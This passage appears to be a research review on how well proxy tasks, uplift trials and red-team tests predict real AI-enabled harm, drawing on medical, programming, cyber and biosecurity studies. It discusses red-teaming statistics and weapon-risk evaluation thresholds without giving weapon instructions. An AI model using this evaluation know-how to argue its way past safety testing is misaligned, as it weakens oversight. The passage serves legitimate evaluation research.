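In medicine, researchers can compare the model's answer with the user's answer on the same problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems at home and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they suspected. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

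On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right response in 56.3% of cases, and people using them in fewer than 44.2%. People without chatbots chose the right response about as often as those with them, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so using the models made people worse at naming conditions. An evaluator who had tested only the models would have expected a large uplift.

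The scoring may have exaggerated the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had an advantage.

In a sample of 30 conversations with the chatbots, more than half began with a user message that left out important information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and users were not good at telling which were right. About 34% of the chatbots' suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions that users finally listed.

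Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the data to see where the accuracy was lost:

| Situation | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| The model reads the doctors' full scenario | 95% |
| The model reads one message from a member of the public | 83% |
| The model has a conversation with the person | 64% |
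| The person gives the final answer | 34% |

A better benchmark, such as one that uses real people's messages, could capture the fall from 95% to 64%. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark could capture the remaining 30 points, because they depend on what people do with the advice. They acknowledge that the exact split may not apply elsewhere, but a similar loss can occur wherever a person has to act on advice.

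Bean and colleagues also tested two substitutes for human participants. The first was the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. These were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The second was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. Using a model to play the novice in an uplift trial could mislead evaluators in the same way.

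#### When the help did reach the user

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a very different result from a trial of 68 medical students, half of whom could use a language model to diagnose written cases. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others.

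Medical training may have helped these students decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much models helped with cell culture. But they excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so their trial provides little evidence about trained people.

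### Expert ratings and patients' recovery

Few studies of AI have measured a proxy and the outcome that matters in the same trial. One that did is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients there in place of doctors, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o that commented on their notes as they wrote them.

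Specialists rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds were 1.74 times as high for an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for an appropriate treatment plan. The researchers also followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08.

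Anyone who had seen only the ratings would have expected a clear benefit, but the trial didn't find one. This doesn't prove that the ratings were a bad surrogate, because the researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the data still fit a 40% reduction in the odds.

Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. Specialists judged 92% of a sample of the tool's most serious warnings mostly or definitely appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully. The trial also found no clear change in whether patients got the right antibiotics, although that estimate was imprecise. Raman and colleagues describe a similar study, in which health workers liked the notes they wrote with a model's help but were no better at choosing which patients to test.

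A specialist who grades a novice's plan for an attack is in much the same position as the specialists who rated these notes.

### Explanations of an AI's decisions

A proxy can also mislead by making people pay more attention than they normally would. A common way to test whether an AI system explains itself well is to ask people to predict what it will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this test with a task in which people made the decision themselves, with the system's advice.

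The decision was whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers by showing similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognized. In the prediction task, 62% of people preferred the similar plates, but in the real task, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients.

The prediction task also hid a difference in performance. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation, even when the AI was wrong. But in the real task, when the AI gave wrong advice, people who saw similar plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients, the explanation people preferred.

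Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but can skip it when making their own. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, their preferences matched those in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder, but 11 people are too few to be sure. Still, uplift trials can also interrupt people. Zhang and colleagues asked participants every 30 minutes for their best guess and their confidence, which may have made them check the models' answers more carefully than they otherwise would have.

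In one respect, the AI's accuracy alone was a good guide to how well people did with its advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, people with its advice 72%, and people without it 46%. Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, the people who got advice did not have to describe the problem to the AI, and its recommendation appeared next to the question.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

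By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on programming benchmarks, and trials with artificial tasks had found that programmers worked 21% or 56% faster with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI also sped up real work. The researchers recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 jobs that needed doing on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each job, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

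Programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI. They had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would shorten it by almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues explain why the artificial tasks were a poor guide. In the trial with the 56% gain, programmers had to build a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Models had probably seen many similar programs in training. In the new trial, programmers worked on projects that averaged over a million lines of code. They knew these projects well but the AI did not, and other programmers checked their work to a high standard.

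Some studies of real work had also found gains, of 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code or changes submitted. AI can increase both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before deciding whether to allow AI.

The result was soon out of date. METR (2026), the group behind the trial, repeated it with newer tools and estimated that AI reduced the time jobs took by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. The true gain may be larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The blogger Dubach's summary reports that 30% to 50% of them kept some jobs out of the trial for this reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one job hard to measure (METR, *February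 2026 progress report*, 2026).

A laboratory trial of novices could have the same problem within a few years. If the people who rely most on AI refuse to join a group that can't use it, the trial will tend to measure AI's effect on people who benefit less from it.

### Security tests and flaws in real software

Computer security is dangerous too, but experts can legally look for flaws in real software, so some practical results are visible. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said its hacking ability had improved sharply. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports further progress on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text, and a large improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But, as the journalist Quinn reported, AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended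 systems.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared such tests with the public evidence of practical gains. The findings differed for two skills that people often treat as one. For *exploiting* flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack, Epoch AI concluded that the improvement was real and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

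The practical gain in *finding* flaws was unclear. Reports of flaws had risen sharply after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that wanted to secure their software. But Anthropic had backed this programme with more than $100 million, and people who spend far more on the search will find more flaws with any good model. Nobody had spent as much on a similar search without Mythos Preview, so there was no comparison group.

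Some sceptics pointed out that another model, GPT-5.5, scored similarly on a range of security tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the tests, because a catastrophe also requires an attacker who wants to cause one and defences that fail, and it may take longer than a few months. The same argument would be just as weak in biology, where attacks are much rarer.

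### What made the proxies mislead

| Feature of the proxy or trial | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tester supplies a complete, well-worded question | Overstates uplift | Medical scenarios |
| The task is small and self-contained | Overstates uplift | Programming exercises |
| Experts rate a document instead of what happens next | Overstates uplift | Notes in Kenyan clinics |
| The task forces people to study the AI's output | Hides differences or reverses preferences | Explanations about food |
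| The model gets no feedback on its mistakes | Understates ability | Laboratory robot |
| Heavy users of AI avoid the comparison group | Understates uplift | METR's second trial |

Half of the errors in the table made AI look more helpful than it was. We can't treat that as the general rate, because researchers are more likely to write about a surprising failure than about a benchmark that worked. Many of the results also come from old models, and METR's second trial shows how quickly results can change.

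Proxies predicted outcomes better when few steps separated the model's answer from the result. The simulated AI's accuracy carried over almost fully to people who saw its advice beside each question, and medical students made correct diagnoses with a model's help. Written biology tasks also involve few steps, which may partly explain the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found. Laboratory work involves more, because the novice has to describe the problem, recognize good advice and then carry it out.

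These cases suggest that a rule-in inference from a model's score alone is unsafe, at least for an average novice. They give more support to a rule-out inference, because people using a model usually did no better than the model did alone. But the robot experiment suggests that a person who reports errors back to the model can get more out of it than a test does. The averages also don't show how well the most skilful users did. A persistent attacker who learns what to ask may get much closer to the model's own score than Bean and colleagues' participants did, but none of these studies measured how close.

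## Arguments and expert judgement about how alike the tasks are

Researchers have checked proxies in medicine and programming against what they stand in for, but nobody can do this for a weapons proxy. So evaluators have to argue that the proxy and target tasks are alike, or ask experts whether they are.

### When failing the proxy rules out the target

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that failing a proxy task rules out success at the dangerous task only if the dangerous task can't be done without succeeding at the proxy. The argument fails if a model can use an unexpected route that avoids the proxy skill, just as someone who can't pick a lock may still get into a house through an open window.

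Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption when the worry is misuse by people. The evaluators would have to understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do, which would be difficult if the attackers had a government's resources. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might find a route that no human would think of. But a model could also suggest an unfamiliar route to a person, so misuse may raise the same problem.

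Their argument concerns a model that fails the proxy outright. In an uplift trial, some people usually succeed in both groups, so knowing that the proxy is necessary for the target supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose a target required all three core tasks from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, so the true rate for similar people in similar conditions is probably below 13%. Their success rate at the target can't be higher than their rate on the core tasks, however much the model helps with the rest of the project. But the trial doesn't limit the ratio between success rates with and without the model, because the model could still make a large difference at later stages. Necessity can therefore support the claim that few people would succeed, but not the claim that the model gives no uplift.

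In the summer of 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). One said that researchers must artificially limit which of the possible routes they study, and warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Another, working on a cybersecurity trial, worried that if the tasks were unrealistic, nobody would have reason to care about the uplift.

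Evaluators who want early warning about future models must also assume that a *precursor*, the weaker ability they look for, will appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show that the precursor has to come first, or that it will come early enough for developers to react. The two abilities might appear together if both depend on a third.

### Steps that the proxy leaves out

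Even if the proxy skill is necessary, the target may require more. Suppose that a model raises success on a proxy from 10% to 20%, and that the target consists of the proxy plus one independent step that 10% of people can manage without help:

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Target, if the model doesn't help with the missing step | 10% × 10% = 1% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 2 |
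| Target, if the model triples success at the missing step | 10% × 10% = 1% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 6 |

The trial would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator could not tell whether its ratio of 2 was right for the target or far too low.

Small effects at missing steps also compound. If a model multiplied people's chances of success by 1.5 at each of the three stages that Hong and colleagues left out (materials, laboratory set-up and joining the tasks together), its effect on the whole project would be about 3.4 times as large as its effect in the trial.

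The multiplication is this simple only if the model doesn't change what kind of person passes the proxy. Suppose that ten out of 100 people pass without a model, and one of those ten manages the missing step. With the model, the same ten pass, along with ten others who would have failed without it. If these extra people each have only a 2% chance of managing the missing step, and the model doesn't help with it, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.2. The ratio is then 1.2 for the target, although it is 2 for the proxy.

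Evaluators can look for this effect inside a harmless project. Of the people who passed cell culture in Hong and colleagues' trial, 14 of the 53 with models went on to produce the virus (26%), compared with 9 of the 42 without (21%). These results give no sign that people who passed with models were more likely to fail at the next stage, but the numbers are small, and the group with models could still use them at that stage.

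### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers can seemingly judge whether rats are a good guide to a chemical's effects on people only if they already know those effects, in which case they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries*, a book that Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Proxy tasks have the same problem, because evaluators use them only when they can't observe the dangerous capability itself.

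Trott objects to assuming that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, because this would make extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. An evaluator who accepted every proxy until somebody named a relevant difference would put the most trust in proxies for the least understood targets.

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the chemical causes harm in the animal. They then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. A late stage that every effect must pass through is especially useful, because earlier differences should show up there.

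His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice, so they needed to know which animal was more like a human. All three species begin to break the poisons down in a similar way, but mice then make them harmless very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Rats and human cells also showed similar kinds of DNA damage. Researchers could conclude that rats were the better guide without deliberately exposing anyone to the poisons.

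The comparison also found more of a certain kind of DNA damage in human cells than in rat cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in humans. Trott adds that the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells in living animals, which could account for some of the difference. Evaluators could similarly treat the uplift measured on a proxy task as a minimum for the target task if a model seemed to help at least as much with every comparable part of the target as with the proxy.

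#### Where the answer falls short

Unlike weapons evaluators, the aflatoxin researchers had the advantage of studying harm that had already occurred. People who had eaten contaminated food had developed liver cancer at a higher rate, but the cause was unclear because many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes explaining an effect already seen in the target from predicting the effect of something that has not happened there yet. He argues that comparative process tracing is of little help with predictions if researchers rely only on the statistical data that economists usually prefer, so they may also need qualitative evidence.

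Evaluators have to predict a new model's effect on weapon-making, but they can compare some early stages of the target and proxy tasks. For instance, authorized specialists could check whether the model's advice about the target is as accurate as its advice about the proxy. This stage matters because Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures in the laboratory trial to bad advice. If the advice about the target were much worse, the proxy would probably exaggerate the threat. Equally good advice would be weaker evidence that the tasks are alike, because evaluators still wouldn't have observed the late stages, which Steel would prefer to examine.

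Khosrowi's account of how two populations can differ also helps show which differences evaluators can correct for. Suppose that smaller classes help pupils more when the teachers are good. If another district has fewer good teachers, researchers can adjust their forecast for it. But that adjustment won't work if good teaching matters less there, or if class size has no effect at all. Similarly, an evaluator who has measured how uplift grows with persistence can adjust for attackers who are more persistent than volunteers. That adjustment will be wrong if persistence matters more in the dangerous project than in the harmless one, or if the dangerous project fails for a reason that is absent from the harmless one.

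An intervention can also change the system around it. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers were better off at first, but landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and stopped hiring poorer neighbours. A capable model might also lead more people to attempt the task, and an uplift trial would miss this because the researchers decide who takes part. If the model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, there would be four times as many successes, but the trial would show only the doubled success rate.

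Weapons evaluators have no statistics from the target, so they have to rely mostly on evidence about mechanisms. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that researchers can sometimes extrapolate without such evidence. That may be true where researchers have good statistics from several populations.

### Putting a number on similarity

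Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure how alike two tasks are. In their example, each task gets 18 ratings between 0 and 1, which cover the thinking it takes, the subjects it draws on, the resources it requires and the risks it carries. If p and t are the ratings of the proxy and the target, and w is the weight given to each feature, the similarity is:

S = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

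A second formula turns the similarity into a probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

They try this on a proxy task of designing a way to make a harmless protein and a target task of planning how to acquire materials that could also be used in a weapon. They get a similarity of 0.78 and a probability of validity of 0.88.

Vaccaro and colleagues say they chose β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59 for illustration, so the 0.88 is not evidence about these tasks. With these values, almost any proxy would look acceptable, because two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being a valid pair. A similarity of 1 would raise the chance only to 91%.

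Readers can't reproduce the 0.78 either, because the example does not include the weights. The similarity formula also needs correcting, because its result depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the top of the fraction and quadruples the bottom, which halves the similarity even though the tasks are the same. With the published ratings, setting all 18 weights to 1 gives a similarity of 0.06, and setting them all to 1/18 gives 1.08. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, does not depend on the scale of the weights and would give 0.90 with equal weights.

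The meaning of "valid" is also unclear, because the main text and the appendix set the two different thresholds mentioned earlier. Testing a pair of tasks with one model gives only one uplift figure for each task, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. Evaluators would have to test each pair with many models.

The main difficulty would remain even with better formulas, because researchers have to measure uplift on the target tasks to estimate β₀ and β₁. This is the extrapolator's circle again, since the proxies were meant to replace those measurements. Researchers could use pairs of harmless tasks to test whether similar tasks show similar uplift, but not whether the pattern extends to weapons.

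The ratings could be useful even without the formulas, because they are easier to dispute than a general claim that the proxy is "realistic". The two tasks in the example have almost the same ratings for subject knowledge but very different ratings for risk. A critic can dispute a particular rating, or argue that how easily others would notice a task doesn't affect whether a model helps with it.

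### What forecasters expected

Experts may know things about the two tasks that no list of features captures. The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check this kind of judgement, because Parry and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. They included superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and models |
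|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

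The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with models would finish. Even the superforecasters' 16% is above the highest rate consistent with the trial data, roughly 13%. But the forecasters may not have been wrong about how much models help in relative terms. Their overall medians of 12% and 27% imply that models would multiply success by about 2.3, which is within the trial's confidence interval for the ratio, whose upper limit is 2.62.

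#### From the trial to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined a large outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

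The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. A fivefold uplift on the proxy therefore corresponded to only about a twofold increase in estimated risk.

These answers fit a simple calculation. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% come from people like the trial's novices, and the other 0.2 from accidents and people with more skill. If only the novices' share is multiplied by five, the total becomes 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%. If it is multiplied by ten, the total becomes 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and a group's medians may not match any one person's view. But the calculation shows how a proxy can be a good guide to what novices can do and a weaker guide to the overall risk.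 Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus.

An earlier study gives reason to doubt such conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

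Experts on the first panel had forecast that the test result would raise the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. Yet Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3's result, and their median was again 0.3%. The surveys used different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But if 1.5% had been a settled view, the later forecasts should have started from about there.

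The two studies also produced puzzlingly similar estimates for different scenarios. The earlier panel's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put it at 1.3% if half the participants completed the three harmless tasks. Perhaps the forecasters saw the harmless tasks as a very close substitute for the dangerous one, or perhaps people answer around 1% for any alarming scenario.

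A few years without such an outbreak wouldn't settle the matter, since an annual risk of 0.3% means one in about 330 years and 1.5% means one in about 67. Forecasts of trial results are easier to check. The same forecasters expect 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if somebody repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Evaluators could give more weight to the people who get such predictions right, though skill at predicting a harmless trial may not carry over to predicting an attack.

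A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests asking domain experts and decision-makers, before the trial starts, how good a proxy is and what each possible result would mean, and recording their answers. This would make it harder for people to change their verdict on the proxy once they know the result, though it would not show that the proxy is valid.

### Novices or trained people

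Designing a proxy also involves choosing whom to test. Most public trials in biology have studied novices, but novices may not be the most dangerous users. Righetti writes for METR that Active Site's trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. He still thinks the trial is informative about other threat models, partly because models that do well on tests in one field tend to do well in other fields. But this correlation across models is only weak evidence of how much a particular model would help a particular kind of person.

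One argument for studying trained people is that they may benefit from a model before novices do, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. If so, an evaluator who waits for novices to succeed will recognise the danger late. Another is that past attackers have had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

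The main reply is that there are far more novices. Whether that matters more depends on how many people in each group would try, and how much the model changes their chances. Suppose that 1,000 novices and one trained biologist want to build a weapon. A model raises each novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and the biologist's from 5% to 10%. The novices together add 0.02 expected successes and the biologist adds 0.05, even though the model triples each novice's chance and only doubles the biologist's. But if the model raised each novice's chance to 1 in 1,000, the novices would add almost one expected success. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, so pointing to the larger number of novices can't settle the dispute.

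Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, give another reason to keep studying novices. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a weak defence. They and their colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. However, the virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey were experts too, yet they expected 30% of novices to finish without a model, and only 6.6% did. The finding that bad advice caused many of the failures supports Jia and colleagues' view better than their experience does.

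"Novice" can also mean someone new to biology, new to AI models, or both, and these meanings are easy to confuse in a trial. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee pointed out that people often confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they might do over the next few years, once they have had practice. Performance after practice matters more for a model that will stay in use. An evaluator could study it by recruiting people who know little biology but are very good at using AI.

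These interviews show what experienced researchers worry about, but they don't measure how often the problems distort a result. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16, of whom only one worked at an AI company. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the laboratory trial, so the paper's agreement with the trial's list of limitations is not independent confirmation. Still, researchers clearly can't recruit actual attackers, so they have to use students or professionals, who have different motives and less to lose.

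Switching to trained participants would also require changing the task, because a working biologist would pass most of the laboratory trial's tasks without help, creating a ceiling effect. Trained people also differ from one another much more than novices do, so each could act as their own comparison by doing two matched tasks in random order, one with a model and one without. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, what people learned from the model might carry over to the task without it.

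## How developers and governments act on proxy results

Small trials often miss real effects. When a small drug trial finds no significant difference between people who got the drug and people who didn't, the regulator will probably refuse to approve the drug, because the company hasn't shown that it works. When a small trial of access to an AI model gets the same result, the developer may conclude that the model is safe to release. Running a weak trial may therefore help an AI developer's case, even though it would hurt a drug company's.

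### The unequal cost of errors

Drug regulators mainly want to avoid approving a drug that doesn't work, because patients would pay for it, suffer its side effects and perhaps miss out on a better treatment. So they assume that a drug does nothing until the company shows otherwise. For evaluators of weapons risks, missing a danger is the worse mistake, because a single attack could kill many people. SecureBio concludes that people will have to act on less certain evidence about AI than they would accept in drug approval.

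This is an argument for reversing the burden of proof, so that evaluators assume dangerous uplift until the data rule it out. Medicine already does something similar when testing for harm. From 2008, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before approval, that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events by more than 80%. A company that tested too few patients could not meet that standard, even if its drug was harmless.

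The burden of proof also affects how researchers should analyse a trial. Researchers who run many tests often correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each, so that they don't mistake chance for a discovery. A strict correction makes a trial less cautious if the researchers are trying to show danger, but more cautious if they are trying to show safety. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections in uplift trials because they can hide a real risk. Gupta and colleagues used one in their planning trial of 527 teams. They found uplift below their threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons, and biology was the area of least concern.

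False alarms are also a problem because they block harmless requests. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm.

The burden of proof can't reverse completely, however, because no developer can prove that a model gives no uplift on the target task when nobody is allowed to measure that uplift. Somebody has to decide how much evidence from proxies is enough.

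### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test shows whether a trial has ruled out an uplift large enough to matter. The evaluator runs a one-sided test against each of two limits chosen in advance, such as risk ratios of 0.5 and 2. Only the upper limit matters for ruling out such an uplift, because a model that hinders attackers is no threat.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect that would be a safety concern. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the confidence interval for the ratio for completing all three core tasks had an upper limit of 2.62, which rules out a fivefold effect. If models had multiplied success by five, about 25 of the 77 people with access to them would have completed all three tasks, but four did.

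This conclusion applies to novices like those in the trial, using mid-2025 models for eight weeks on harmless tasks. It does not yet extend to the target task. If the true ratio on the proxy were 2.62, a model that nearly doubled people's chances at the steps the proxy leaves out would raise the ratio for the whole project to 5. The conclusion is also retrospective, because Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit and did not set an upper limit in advance.

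A stricter limit would have changed the verdict. The last column of this table gives the approximate number of people needed for a 95% chance of passing the test, if 6.6% succeed without models and models make no difference:

| Largest tolerable ratio | Did the trial exclude a larger one? | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 120 |
| 2 | No | 640 |
| 1.5 | No | 1,900 |

Vaccaro and colleagues don't explain why 5 should be the limit, and Anthropic has used a much lower one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the company registered a threshold of 2 for trials in which graders scored written laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 reached a ratio of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, both under the threshold. But Opus 4.5 would almost certainly have failed an equivalence test with the same limit, because the confidence interval around 1.97 would have to be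 extremely narrow to exclude a true ratio of 2.

If more than 20% of people can finish a task without help, no model can raise the success rate fivefold, so every model would stay under a limit of 5. Because of this ceiling effect, evaluators have to set the task's difficulty and the limit together.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for description over such verdicts, partly on the grounds that regulators and designers don't currently face a simple "go/no-go" decision. But a developer about to release a model must choose its safeguards.

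### How much a clean result can prove

Developers also test models by *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. The testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful answers. The risky model had a 59% chance of producing this result and the acceptable model a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances is:

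(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

The result therefore lowers the odds that the model is risky by less than a quarter. If the rates were ten times as high, the same clean result would lower the odds by about 93%, so a clean test is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones.

Kaur derives the amount of evidence required from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. The ratio calculated above then has to be no higher than:

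1 ÷ (L × O)

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start out even, the ratio must fall to 0.01. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if a risky model fails once in 100 prompts, but about 92,000 if it fails once in 10,000.

A better test can replace a larger one. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rate of one in 1,000. But testers can learn the 90% figure only by trying the campaign on models known to have the dangerous capability. When that capability is helping to build a weapon, nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would identify such a model. Kaur also shows that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm from other prompts unless there is some reason to link the two, which is also the problem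 with proxy tasks.

Kaur leaves human uplift trials to future work, but evaluators can roughly apply the same rule for weighing missed dangers against false alarms. Hong and colleagues' result is about 39 times as likely if models make no difference as if they multiply success by five (using the success rate without models that best fits the data in each case). Starting from even odds, this is enough evidence against a fivefold effect for an evaluator who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not for one who thinks it is 100 times as bad. It would also satisfy the second evaluator if the odds had been ten to one against a fivefold effect before the trial. The trial hardly helps either evaluator rule out a doubling, because the result is only 2.6 times as likely if models make no difference as if they double success.

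### The hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons by how convincing it is:

| Tier | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical arguments, interviews and forecasts | Sceptics can easily dismiss them |
| 2 | Tests of the model, from quizzes to simulated research | Their link to real harm is poorly understood |
| 3 | Laboratory uplift trials | They are slow and expensive |
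| 4 | Actual attacks and near misses | They come too late |

Striking demonstrations, such as a transcript of a model giving dangerous advice, do not have their own tier. They can show that something is possible, but SecureBio sees them mainly as a way to present other evidence.

A higher tier does not always provide better evidence, and a good written test can be more useful than a badly designed trial. SecureBio considers a trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than an anecdote, and warns that people may read a badly designed trial as showing no risk when it could not have revealed one.

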